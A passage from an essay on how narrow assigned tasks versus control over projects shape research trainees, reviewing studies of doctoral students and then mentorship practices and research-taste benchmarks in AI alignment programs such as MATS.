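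Ginther also told Research Professional News, for *Study finds that as the average team size grows, outcomes for early career researchers decline*, that more information about individual contributions would help. Journals began to require contribution statements at different times, so researchers could run a better test by checking whether junior scientists' prospects improved in the fields whose journals required them first. If credit is the problem, prospects in those fields should have improved even though the training stayed the same.

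A little evidence about credit comes from individual trainees. According to *Research independence*, Shibayama's 2019 study of 791 Japanese doctoral students found that those with more independence in choosing their subject received more credit for the results and were more likely to pursue academic careers. So the trainees who practice choosing a question may also be the ones who get the credit, which makes the two explanations hard to separate even for individuals.

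### What group size reveals about narrow tasks

Neither study observed trainees' daily work, which a large group could make either narrower or broader. A busy supervisor with twenty trainees might give each of them one step of a large project, or might have no time to plan their experiments and let them plan their own.

Two anonymous Slashdot comments give different accounts of large laboratories. One commenter reported choosing a huge laboratory so that the advisor would leave them alone, and finishing in three years. Another said that large laboratories often pick a "golden student" and have other students run experiments for that student. If both accounts are accurate, trainees in groups of the same size, or even in the same group, can have very different jobs. The number of authors on a paper also doesn't show how many of them helped to lead the work.

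Large groups also tend to have more prestige and money, they attract different applicants, and their members compete for the supervisor's time. Some of these differences can vary separately. NERDS describes itself as a fairly big group with several mentors who aren't too busy, so its trainees may get plenty of attention. If attention is what matters, adding mentors could help trainees in a large group even if their tasks stayed narrow.

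Researchers who leave academia haven't necessarily failed to learn to lead. Kelley's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* describes a Cornell University study in which many young scientists lost interest in faculty careers rather than being forced out. Conditions outside the laboratory matter too. In *Before the Exodus*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists shortly after major changes to American science funding began in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they had felt that way six months earlier, and their training can't have changed much in that time.

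Testing whether narrow work explains the lower survival of trainees from large groups would require data on both group size and what the trainees did. No large study of careers seems to have measured both directly. Wang and Shibayama came close. They found that freedom under a creative supervisor predicted later creativity only among students who were their laboratory's sole graduate that year, but the number of graduates in one year is a crude measure of group size.

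*Research independence* reports that French students wrote theses closer to their supervisor's own work when the supervisor had more papers, citations and coauthors. The link with papers was tiny, at 0.0012 standard deviations per extra paper, and part of it arises because a supervisor with more papers is more likely to have one that resembles any given thesis. The study measured thesis topics rather than the tasks students were assigned.

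Researchers could now add contribution statements to the family trees. PLoS papers have carried usable statements since at least 2006, so a study that waited 25 years to see who became a supervisor could not finish until the early 2030s. A study of who was still publishing after ten years could start now. It could compare trainees from groups of the same size who had different roles on their early papers, and trainees from groups of different sizes who had similar roles.

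## Tests of research skill and observation inside labs

Career records depend on who gets credit and how many posts are available, as well as on skill. These other factors affect tests of skill less, because a rater can judge the hypothesis and design in a trainee's research proposal without knowing whether anyone later hired the trainee. David Feldon, who studies how people learn to do research, has led two studies of this kind.

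### Graduate students who also taught

*Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills* (Feldon, Peugh and colleagues, 2011) compared 95 science and engineering students at three universities in the eastern United States. All were in the first three years of a master's or doctoral program. Forty-six only did research, while 49 also taught, either in undergraduate courses or alongside middle school teachers.

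Each student wrote a research proposal in early fall and submitted a revised version in late spring. At least two raters scored each proposal on ten skills and discussed any disagreements until they agreed on a score. On two of the skills, writing testable hypotheses and designing a study, students who taught improved more than those who only did research. The differences are given as 0.40 and 0.478 standard deviations in the text, but as 0.58 and 0.63 in the graph captions. On the lower figures, the average student who taught would do better than about two-thirds of those who only did research.

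Feldon and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A new research assistant often arrives after someone else has written the grant proposal and made the main design decisions. Someone who teaches a class in which students investigate different problems has to think through the aims and methods of many small studies and explain that thinking aloud. The students who taught presumably had less time for research, yet they got better at designing it, as we would expect if practice improves design skill. The explanation also suggests that the trainee with the finished probe could practice design by helping a few beginners plan small tests, even if the supervisor kept control of the main project.

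The researchers did not randomly assign students to teach. They adjusted for previous research experience, two tests of scientific reasoning and scores on the first proposal, but not for things like enthusiasm. They also made ten comparisons. If we tighten the usual 5% threshold to 0.5% to allow for that, the result for design passes (0.2%) and the one for hypotheses narrowly fails (0.6%). They didn't record how much say each research assistant had in their own project, so we are assuming that the research-only students had narrow tasks.

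### Who doctoral students learn from

The second study, Feldon, Litson and colleagues' *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, is larger and followed students for longer. In it, 336 biology students who started doctorates at 53 American universities in 2014 agreed to send in a recent piece of research writing, entirely their own, every year for four years. Two raters, working blind, scored each piece from 0 to 3.25 on twelve skills, including forming hypotheses, choosing controls, designing experiments and spotting alternative explanations. The raters agreed closely.

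The analysis covers 297 of these students. Over the four years, scores rose steadily for about 35% of them, fell and then rose for 13%, and stayed flat or declined slightly for 52%. This casts some doubt on the assumption that several years in a laboratory are enough to teach research skills. However, 57% of the scores were missing by the fourth year. Students also submitted different kinds of document, from exam papers to draft articles, which may explain some of the changes in score.

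Feldon and colleagues asked second-year students which of seven kinds of laboratory member took part in each of ten activities, such as discussing the field, identifying a question or collecting data. This gave 70 possible predictors of improvement. Eight more covered students' backgrounds and their dealings with faculty and peers.

Nothing that supervisors did predicted improvement, but some of the things that postdocs and senior students did were good predictors:

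| What happened in the laboratory | What it predicted | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior students used the research literature | Moving up a skill group, or staying in the top one, from year 2 to year 3 | 3.85 | 1.07 to 13.89 |
| Postdocs joined discussions | The same, from year 3 to year 4 | 5.14 | 1.69 to 15.60 |
| Senior students joined discussions | The same, from year 3 to year 4 | 4.50 | 1.39 to 14.58 |
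| Postdocs joined discussions | Steady improvement over four years | 4.20 | 1.59 to 11.10 |

The abstract describes students as "over 4 times as likely" to improve, but these are ratios of odds, which exaggerate the difference when the outcome is common. Suppose a student has a 20% chance of steady improvement in a laboratory where postdocs stay out of discussions. With an odds ratio of 4.20, the chance where postdocs join in would be

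$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times 4.20 = 1.05, \qquad \frac{1.05}{1 + 1.05} \approx 0.51$$

or about 51%, which is roughly two and a half times as high. That would still be a big effect. The results for the fourth year are shakier, because only 7% of students made a positive move that year. In a sample of 297, that is about 21 people.

Discussion might matter so much partly because, in the cognitive apprenticeship model, it is where people explain why they prefer one experiment to another. Postdocs also teach techniques. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom*, which also covers students in the United States, 26 of 32 students said they had learned their techniques mainly from postdocs or more senior students. Another possible explanation is that lively laboratories attract better students. Money seems a less likely explanation, because merely having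 postdocs in the laboratory didn't predict improvement.

Supervisors may still matter. If nearly all of them join laboratory discussions, there is little variation from which to estimate the effect of their taking part.

One of the 70 predictors, whether junior graduate students took part in identifying the research question, is closely related to narrow assignments. It did not significantly predict improvement, and neither did their taking part in forming hypotheses or designing experiments. I think this is only weak evidence against the practice explanation. A student could tick the box because of what another junior student did, and "taking part" might mean attending a meeting without speaking. The ranges in the table are also so wide that the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

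A student who writes alone about an experiment that the supervisor designed can still get high marks for experimental design. The raters also did not score whether the question was worth asking, so even an accurate score would be weak evidence of research taste and no evidence of the ability to run a team.

### Giving trainees more control

Neither of Feldon's studies varied how much of a project trainees controlled. An undergraduate research course would be a convenient place to test this. The instructor could give a randomly chosen half of the groups a question and a finished plan, and let the other half choose their own. At the end, every student would design a new study alone, and raters who didn't know which half the student had been in would score it. Both halves would need equally good explanations during the course, so that only their control over the project differed.

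Such an experiment would deal with selection, but it would cover only a few months of learning by beginners, who might well do better with a ready-made plan.

Medicine has a similar problem with higher stakes. Hospital residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, have to make decisions to learn how, but patients suffer from their mistakes. Wang and Shibayama noted that residents make medical errors when they have too little supervision. In surgery, a resident can perform one step of an operation while a senior surgeon stands at the table, ready to take over in seconds. This gives the resident real responsibility early while keeping the patient fairly safe.

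A research supervisor can rarely step in as quickly as a surgical one, because a badly chosen question may look fine for months. But a wasted experiment usually does far less harm than a botched operation. That seems to me a reason to give research trainees more freedom than surgical ones, provided somebody keeps checking on them, since a failed project often harms the trainee.

Dinsmore and Roksa (2023), in *Inequalities in Becoming a Scholar*, describe two students who had plenty of ownership of their work but lost their advisors' help when they most needed it. Both had thought up ambitious projects, which their advisors supported at first. When the projects didn't go as planned, the students felt that their advisors had withdrawn that support, and heard from them infrequently.

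### Students who extend the laboratory's project

Those two were among 79 biology students whom Dinsmore and Roksa interviewed after the fourth year of their doctorates. Most of the others fell into three fairly distinct types.

*Scholars* chose and shaped their own projects and had an advisor who was available when they got stuck. *Subordinates* mostly extended the laboratory's existing work. One of them, Judy, had a dissertation in three parts. She had finished one project after the student in charge left and taken over another that had already changed hands a few times, and she was writing up a third that a previous student had started. *Marginals*, the group that included the two men with failed projects, got little support.

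Judy's dissertation is a very clear example of narrow assignment, at least in where its questions came from. But students also argued for their own approaches. Mila disagreed with her advisor about how to analyze her data and pushed for a different method. Isabella wanted to try "crazy ideas" while her advisor preferred established methods, and they compromised. Both had to defend a research decision to someone more senior, which is practice that a student with complete freedom might not get.

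Among scholars, 36% collaborated with senior researchers outside the university, compared with 25% of subordinates and 11% of marginals. Scholars tended to supply the ideas for these collaborations, while subordinates more often handled a technical part of a project their advisor had conceived. Subordinates therefore had less chance to show outsiders that they could lead, which could contribute to their getting less credit later, even if their skills were just as good.

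Race and gender were strongly related to which type of relationship students had:

| Students | Scholars | Subordinates | Marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| White women | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Minority men | 0% | 29% | 71% |
| Minority women | 0% | 56% | 44% |

The study counts students as minorities if they reported being Black, Latino or American Indian. It included only eight minority men, so their percentages could easily have been different. Still, the gap between white men and white women is hard to explain if supervisors simply give the most freedom to the most able students, which slightly weakens the selection explanation. Discrimination may also explain some of the link between narrow work and worse careers, since the same people may face bias when they apply for jobs.

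Several women in the marginal group had a different problem. Work for other people crowded out their own. Candace estimated that she had spent 75% to 80% of her time on a paper where she wasn't the first author. When women like her objected to the extra work, their relationships with their advisors often got worse.

Dinsmore and Roksa describe the subordinates' experience as closer to that of a postdoc or technician than to that of a principal investigator. They didn't follow the students into later jobs, so we don't know how many subordinates went on to lead research.

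### The craft learned on someone else's question

Judy's situation fits the older research on doctoral training. *Rhythms of work*, citing a 2001 study by the sociologists Sara Delamont and Paul Atkinson, describes the usual picture of a science doctorate, in which the student spends the day at the bench trying to get stable, usable results, as part of a supportive team, on a project that belongs to the supervisor's research program. A related chapter, Delamont, Atkinson and Parry's *Appliance Science*, is mainly about how students become biochemists, partly because so few people had observed anyone becoming a scientist.

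Students who learn this way are largely learning a craft. Getting a reaction or an instrument to work takes skills that are difficult to write down, and things go wrong constantly. In *The Cycle of Doubt*, Woo and Walsh (2025) watched laboratory scientists deal with failures to produce data and studied what the scientists blamed. An experiment can fail because of a bad sample, a faulty machine, a clumsy researcher or a wrong idea, and someone has to work out which.

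A trainee on a narrow assignment can practice that kind of diagnosis even though they didn't choose the question. In the probe project, a trainee who has tracked down fifty formatting bugs is better prepared to recognize an odd score that isn't a bug. A research lead needs the same judgment to decide whether a project is struggling because of a bad idea or just a bad dataset.

But a craft can be learned with very little explanation. Feldon and colleagues, citing Delamont and Atkinson's study, point out that research assistants don't necessarily have to explain their own reasoning. If so, an assistant could become very good at making experiments work and still have trouble explaining why they are worth doing.

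A junior researcher can also own a project and do the bench work. *Rhythms of work* describes a student who came with his own idea for a project instead of taking one from his supervisor. He still manipulated embryos, did molecular cloning, stained samples with antibodies and trained younger students. To an observer, his days might have looked much like those of someone with a narrow assignment.

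### What students describe as the turning point

Blaney, Wofford and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomy and Privilege in Doctoral Education*, asked 66 biology students every year for four years how their training was going. Those who felt they were becoming independent usually changed gradually, often around the fourth year. Aaron dated the change to when he came up with projects his boss hadn't asked for, and they worked. For Anthony, an important sign was that his advisor had begun to consult him about plans. Marie talked about finally getting good data for a first-author paper.

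These experiences are different. Aaron chose a question and got an answer, which is the feedback a narrow assignment leaves out. Anthony gained influence over other people's work. Marie's turning point could have happened on a project her supervisor had designed entirely. If a survey asked whether they had become independent, all three might say yes.

By the fourth year, 31 of the 66 students described themselves as highly autonomous. Seven still felt they lacked autonomy in their daily work, thought their skills had stopped improving, and worried they might not be ready for an academic career. Jane felt she had reached a "plateau" in her fourth year, doing much the same work every day. She was technically competent but had few chances to make her own choices. Yet Blaney and colleagues' interview summary lists her autonomy as high, so it isn't clear that a lack of autonomy explains the plateau.

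Antonia's story fits the motivation explanation better. Her advisor made her stop a project and write up the results although she thought the project needed more work. At first this made her want to run her own laboratory and treat people better. Later she decided to leave for industry, and by the fourth year she mostly wanted to finish.

Interviews like these can show how a change came about, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. Blaney and colleagues warn against judging a theme's importance by their counts. They interviewed 143 students in the first year but only 66 in all four years, and the others may well have had worse experiences. Men were also more likely than women to call themselves "independent", so some differences in reported autonomy may be differences in vocabulary.

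The interview studies also don't independently confirm each other. Dinsmore and Roksa drew their students from the 336 in Feldon's second study, as did Blaney and colleagues, and several of the same people appear in both. But because the cohort also submitted writing every year, researchers could check whether the students who felt they had plateaued really had lower or flatter scores. That would be a much more direct test of narrow work than either the scores or the interviews alone.

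### Independence after the doctorate

Four years of scores and interviews may end too early to capture the move to independent research. Laudel and Gläser (2007), in *From apprentice to colleague*, argue that this move increasingly happens between the doctorate and the first ordinary academic job. Their pilot study reused interviews with early-career researchers in Australia, most of them in posts that combined teaching and research.

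They found that the transition took longer when a researcher's organizational, cognitive and community careers advanced at different rates, for example if someone gets a lectureship before having a line of research to pursue. A successful doctorate and a period of intensive research before taking a normal academic job mattered most. The biggest obstacle was a lack of time for research.

Laudel and Gläser's finding is more hopeful for people with narrow doctorates than the Japanese survey on rank, in which responsibility during the postdoc did not clearly predict promotion. If they are right, a trainee who spent the doctorate on a supervisor's questions might still catch up with a few years of protected time. But a postdoc spent running someone else's experiments could be intensive without giving the trainee any practice at choosing questions. The study is also too small to show how often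 people catch up.

Stavropoulou and Viney interviewed 51 British medical researchers who had won early-career awards and held focus groups with 95, using a version of Snakes and Ladders to prompt discussion of what had helped or hindered them. Many felt that their universities still failed to treat them as independent, even with their own grants. Funding and institutional support affected their progress more than personal characteristics such as motivation. Everyone in the study had already won a competitive award, though, so it doesn't show how much personal ability matters for winning one.

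A 2026 study led by Yusuke Sakurai of Hiroshima University treats independence as something people can gain and lose throughout a career. According to Asia Research News' *Why researcher independence doesn't start or end with a PhD*, Sakurai and five other education researchers, at stages from the doctorate to mid-career, drew their own careers as rivers with bends, rapids and calm stretches. They described a "bumpy" process in which confidence depended partly on recognition from others. Even experienced researchers could struggle to feel independent if they weren't free to choose their projects.

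Six people studying themselves can't establish what usually happens, and education researchers probably depend less on a shared laboratory than biologists do. The six listed reviewing other people's work and mentoring others among their formative experiences, along with conferences, job searches and rejections. Feldon's teaching assistants improved at designing studies while doing something similar. Reviewing and mentoring both involve judging someone else's research, so a supervisor could offer them to a trainee long before handing over a whole project.

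## Newcomers to AI alignment research given specified subtasks

The university trainees in these studies had years to become independent. People who move into AI alignment research often get about three months of mentored work before they apply for jobs, so one narrow assignment can be their whole training.

Alignment research includes mathematical theory, studies of what happens inside models (such as the deception probe), and many experiments on how models behave. For their *TASTE* test, Baig and colleagues drew on three experimental areas. Researchers in *AI control* look for ways to keep a model's actions harmless even in adversarial situations. *Model organisms* are models that researchers deliberately build with a particular fault in order to study it. *Scalable oversight* is about supervising models more capable than their supervisors.

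Alignment researchers have a harder time than biologists finding out whether a question was worth asking, because much of their work is about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Someone who tests a deception probe may never learn whether it would have detected deception in the model they were worried about.

### Who chooses the project

The best-documented way into the field is MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. Its fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, with mentors from organizations such as Anthropic and Redwood Research, and some then get an extension. Each mentor or group of mentors runs a *stream* with its own research agenda. The stream descriptions that MATS publishes for applicants differ a lot in how much they leave to the fellow:

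| Stream | Who sets the question | What the fellow decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | The mentors assign the direction | Tactics |
| AI control | The mentor proposes several projects | Which project to take, or a different one to pitch |
| "Megastream", shared by many mentors | Dozens of researchers pitch projects, and fellows can pitch too | Which projects to try out for about a week, and which to list as preferences |
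| Alignment Research Center (theory) | Mentor and fellow, within the center's research goals | A share in choosing each project, usually more than one |
| Agent foundations (theory of when people can trust an AI) | Mentor and fellow, by about the second week | A share in choosing the topic |

About a quarter of the 60 fellows in the summer 2023 program told MATS that they had total control over their research direction. Another quarter had received a project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between.

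Picking from a list is a choice, but an easier one than a research lead faces, because someone experienced has already removed the bad options. The megastream also gives participants a week to try several projects and drop the ones that look weak, which few beginners get. After that, the mentor who pitched the project makes most of the decisions at its key milestones. In the probe project, the supervisor would therefore decide whether to continue, change course or stop.

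In an older description of the MATS stream *Aligning Language Models*, Ethan Perez of Anthropic explained that he limited fellows' choice of projects because he wanted them to learn to execute a well-scoped project "as a first step for getting into research". Fellows rated several of his ideas by interest and he matched them to one, though people who had already led at least two machine-learning projects could negotiate. Two to four people worked full time on each project, usually with a more experienced advisor. A fellow working on one part could therefore see the other parts, unlike some of the apprentice butchers.

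Perez's application form also asked how excited people were about a well-scoped project compared with one they scoped themselves. Applicants who most wanted to choose their own questions may have gone elsewhere. If his fellows later led research less often than others, their weaker preference for choosing their own questions could be the reason.

Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months. According to its Alignment Science blog, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. Baig and colleagues collected 93 of these pitches, written by full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. A typical pitch is about 700 words and describes work for one or two people, with up to $15,000 a month for computing.

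A pitch of that length has room for the problem, the question and an outline of the method. A fellow pitched the probe project this way would receive the topic and the hypothesis but would still have to make many of the planning decisions, such as which instructions to train on and how many false alarms to tolerate. That is a much broader job than filling in a table of scores for twelve datasets. Most of the streams above give newcomers a specified project, which is a different kind of training from a specified subtask.

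### Learning to run experiments first

Neel Nanda, who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, gives the most detailed argument for leaving the choice of research question until later. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), his guide to studying the inner workings of models, advises newcomers to learn the skills with the fastest feedback first, so they learn to run and interpret experiments well before they learn to choose problems.

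Nanda suggests that newcomers spend at most a month on the basics, such as coding a small language model and learning the standard techniques. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days and ending with at least an hour's review of what went wrong. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks and by default drop the project at the end of each one. Nanda wants people to wait until this stage to practice having ideas, for instance by writing down at least 20 in an hour and then picking out the best. He suggests that anyone who needs a good problem sooner "cheat" by extending a published paper or asking a mentor for one.

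A three-day project is much less narrow than running someone else's probe, because the newcomer forms a hunch, designs a test of it, tries to prove it wrong and decides when to give up. Two to four weeks leaves room for two to twenty such projects. The newcomer also starts choosing problems within about two months, so Nanda's argument doesn't support giving someone the same narrow task in their third year.

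Nanda's argument depends on the quick skills being a good foundation for the slow ones. That seems likely for experimental work, where someone who has seen many experiments fail will be better at guessing which project is feasible. It is less obvious that running experiments teaches anyone which problems matter. Nanda relies on his extensive experience as a mentor, but he doesn't compare fellows who learned the skills in different orders.

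He also suggests that trainees learn from a mentor's decisions by restating the mentor's reasoning in their own words and asking what they got wrong. In the cognitive apprenticeship model, the expert is supposed to volunteer this reasoning, but a trainee with a silent supervisor can ask for it. For example, a trainee told to run a finished probe could guess why the supervisor rejected the other eleven ideas for the project, and then ask.

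Arthur Conmy, another MATS mentor, has a more practical reason for looking for people who can already execute. He values a sense of which next steps are right, but his stream description says he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to work fast. A weekly meeting is long enough to correct a fellow's direction but too short to make a slow programmer fast. That is a good reason to choose fast programmers. But if the mentor steers every week, the fellow may never have to choose the next steps themselves, and a successful paper won't show whether they could have.

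### Letting newcomers develop their own ideas

Few mentors seem to argue openly that newcomers should begin by choosing problems. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, who run a MATS stream called Team Shard, come closest. In *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*, they promise to help fellows use "latent abilities" and quote several former fellows. One liked being able to have lots of ideas and change direction at little risk. Another had learned to form their own opinions about alignment, turn them into hypotheses and test them. A third said Turner had encouraged them to take their ideas seriously. Because these quotations come from an advertisement, they show what the mentors value but are poor evidence of what fellows usually learn.

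Interviews that MATS conducted in 2024 provide a better argument for practicing early. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is an online handle) conducted 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others. They sorted researchers into three rough types:

- **Connectors** have original ideas about what the field should study and link theory to experiments.
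- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and learn from each result.
- **Amplifiers** understand the research well enough to contribute but are most useful for managing people and projects.

Interviewees repeatedly said that study and experiments alone don't fully develop a connector's skills. Connectors read widely and keep arguing with colleagues who can find flaws in their ideas. According to yams and colleagues, people get better at reasoning about AI safety only by doing it. This is the practice explanation applied to one part of a research lead's job, and it implies that a year of running other people's probes would teach a junior researcher little about that part.

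The main argument against it, from the same interviews, is that inexperienced connectors tend not to contribute much and that developing them takes many conversations with experts who have little time. One interviewee, asked whether their organization could use another person with big ideas, replied that there were already many such people "who don't actually have very good ideas."

Nanda also says that beginners often become convinced of a research direction well before they can tell when a direction is bad. Still, he thinks that pursuing an exciting idea once or twice and finding out it was wrong is a good lesson.

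The two sides agree that people learn from their own bad choices, and much of their disagreement is about how much a bad choice sets someone back. In one of Nanda's throwaway projects, it wastes three days. In a 12-week fellowship, it can leave the fellow without the only paper they were going to show employers. Programs also have a reason to avoid such failures. When Anthropic advertised its 2026 fellowships, it told applicants that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. A program that let everyone choose their first question would probably have a lower figure, even if its fellows learned more about choosing questions.

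One way to avoid this is to put the risky choices first and keep them small. The megastream's trial week partly does this. A mentor in any stream could ask the fellow to spend three days on their own idea before starting the assigned project, and then go over with them why it did or didn't work.

### Whether the field needs more research leads

Some people may not need to move beyond narrow work. Most of the organizations in the 2024 interviews wanted iterators. Safety teams at the largest AI companies had a backlog of experiments to run. Small organizations usually existed to pursue one founder's ideas, and the founder needed people to test those ideas rather than a second founder. Funders of independent researchers also said they would prefer more proposals on a few established directions.

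On this view, a trainee who becomes excellent at running experiments has succeeded, even if they never choose a research question. Yams and colleagues say that some iterators may never lead a team. They also say that iterators become useful much earlier than connectors, since a field with many untested ideas benefits from anyone who can test one properly.

Iterators do more than carry out instructions. The experienced ones whom the large companies wanted could design a series of experiments, predict how each would turn out, and run them. Perez, the report's main example of an iterator, leads a team. Yams and colleagues think iterators can develop good research taste by both running many experiments and taking part in the field's wider discussions. A trainee who receives datasets by email and sends back scores runs experiments but takes no part in those discussions.

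Several growing organizations said in the interviews that they wanted amplifiers with strong research taste, but had noticed that people with strong taste and vision were often worse at compromise. They chose people who could cooperate and let existing leaders supply the vision. Someone trained on narrow tasks could therefore end up managing other researchers without becoming good at picking problems. On the podcast Into AI Safety about 18 months later, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, still called amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" of building the field.

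MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in late 2025. It reported that organizations still strongly preferred iterators, but that most technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. The report describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. When asked in the comments how well the 2024 findings had held up, the report's author replied that labs now wanted something closer to a mixture of connector and iterator, or at least an iterator with extremely good taste.

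The organizations also had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they tended to hire people who needed little supervision. This puts people who have only done closely specified work at a disadvantage. Employers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who executes well under close supervision. They wanted mentors to give each fellow a structured evaluation of research taste, independence and speed, which would also ease the credit problem.

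FAR.AI's and Palisade's advertisements for research leads, described above, fit the later interviews better than the earlier ones, since both organizations wanted someone who could set a direction and still write code. However, advertisements for leads naturally ask for leadership, and they don't show how many such posts exist compared with posts for people who run experiments. The interviews are also summaries of impressions, mostly from people who hire, and an employer may want someone who executes well this year without caring whether the job helps that person lead a team in ten years.

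### Alumni who became leads

Some people have gone quickly from these programs to leading research. Turner and Cloud report that Lisa Thiergart, a fellow in the third MATS program, became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cloud was a fellow in the sixth program and began the seventh as Turner's co-mentor. In an alumni survey, one respondent told MATS that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, would not exist without the program. Timaeus, another research organization, also came from MATS alumni.

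These cases show that newcomers to the field can spend a few months in such a program and still go on to lead, but they don't show that the program taught them how. Someone who goes from fellow to co-mentor in a single round was probably close to that level on arrival. Yams and colleagues say that MATS finds it more reliable to select applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch.

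The survey behind these examples went to everyone in the first four programs, and MATS reports that 72 people, or 46%, completed it. Sixteen of them described an extra "impactful outcome", a category that included founding an organization but also volunteering for one, so it doesn't show how many became research leads. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 didn't answer. The share of all alumni with such an outcome could therefore be anywhere from 10%, if none of those 85 had one, to 64%, if all of them did. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because people with good news are more likely to answer.

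MATS has also asked fellows and mentors directly about research taste. At the end of the summer 2023 program, fellows rated how much it had improved their ability to steer their own research at about 7 out of 10, and their ability to explain how their research would lead to good outcomes at about 6. Mentors rated fellows' ability to steer research at an average of 7.1, where 7 meant a fellow could usually find and pursue fruitful directions independently and 10 meant they could lead a research team.

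That is encouraging, but the mentors didn't rate fellows at the start, so their ratings can't show improvement. Mentors also had different standards. Fellows who have just spent a summer on research are poor judges of their own taste, particularly if, as Nanda thinks, confidence develops before judgment.

The most serious gap is that none of these results separates fellows by how much of the project they controlled. MATS came close for summer 2023, because it asked fellows how much creative control they'd had and later surveyed the same cohort about their careers. But with 60 fellows, the quarter with total control and the quarter with assigned or listed projects would each be 15 people. At a 46% response rate, the comparison would be between two groups of about seven, who had also chosen different mentors and had different levels of experience, so even a large effect would be undetectable.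 Combining several later cohorts could provide enough people, if MATS recorded each fellow's ability at entry and control over the separate functions.

### Measuring research taste before and after

Testing newcomers at the start and end of the program would avoid relying on memory or job titles. *TASTE* is the obvious candidate, although Baig and colleagues built it to test AI models. Test-takers pick the proposal they think is better in each pair and are scored on how often they match an experienced researcher's preference.

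To build their set of proposal pairs, Baig and colleagues took the pitches from Anthropic's fellowship and had a language model work out questions that might have prompted them. The model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of these questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. In each of the final 92 pairs, one researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points after discussion. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs.

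The estimate of 77% human agreement takes each proposal's score separately, often from two different people. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals. A trainee reads both proposals, so 83% seems the fairer target for them.

Suppose a fellow judges half of the pairs before the program and the other half afterwards. If their true rate of matching the experts is $p$ and they judge $n$ pairs, luck gives each score a standard error of

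$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $n = 46$, the standard error of one score is about 7 percentage points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so its 95% range is roughly 20 points either way. *TASTE* therefore can't show whether one fellow's taste has improved unless the improvement is very large.

The test could work for groups. Suppose 120 fellows were split at random, with 60 given specified projects and 60 choosing their own. If everyone judged the same pairs, chance errors would mostly average out, and the difference between the groups' gains would be accurate to about 4 points, or somewhat worse because people also differ in how much they really improve. MATS had 120 fellows in summer 2026, so a single cohort would be large enough in principle. But mentors would have to agree to supervise either kind of project, and many wouldn't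 want to. The 92 pairs also draw on only 50 proposals, so the second round would need new pairs to keep fellows from relying on their memory of the first.

A higher score on the test could reflect better taste, more careful reading or greater knowledge of the literature. When Baig and colleagues studied why the experts disagreed, they traced 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to someone not knowing about relevant earlier work. Only 44% came from different expectations about what would work or from different views of importance, tractability and novelty, which are closer to what people mean by taste. Careful reading and knowledge of the literature are useful, but a fellow can improve at both without choosing a project.

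The ten raters came from MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research center, and had six months to four years of experience in the field. A fellow who spends a summer among such people may learn to share their preferences, right or wrong. One reader of Baig and colleagues' announcement worked out that the raters had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, so a trainee could lose marks for noticing a flaw that takes half an hour to find.

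Other tests replace the experts' opinions with results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, give a person or a model a fixed problem in AI development and ask them to design experiments. They can't write any code. An AI agent, the same one for everybody, runs each experiment and reports back, and the designer uses the results to plan the next one. The measure is how much computing time the designer needs to reach a given score:

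$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the best expert needed}}{\text{computing time this person needed}}$$

Someone who needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. If a fellow did one such task before a program and a similar one after it, a rise in the multiplier would mean their experiments had become more informative. This measure is attractive for studying narrow assignments because a trainee who has spent three months writing code gets no advantage from coding faster.

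*TasteVal* supplies the problem, so it tests planning and interpretation but not the choice of topic. Each attempt also allows up to 40 hours on an expensive chip and 120 hours in all, which is a lot to ask of a fellow twice in one summer. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback, which the most important alignment problems often lack.

Tests of topic choice have their own problems. *TastyBench* tests how well someone can predict which papers will gain citations fastest, which its creators suspect is a poor substitute for taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals written from the literature of 2025 with what the same research communities published in 2026, so a researcher who saw an important problem that everyone else had missed would score badly. For fellows, the most informative combination may be *TASTE* for choosing between ideas, a short version of *TasteVal*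 for design, and a proposal of their own that experts grade without knowing the fellow's identity or training.

### When AI agents do the subtasks

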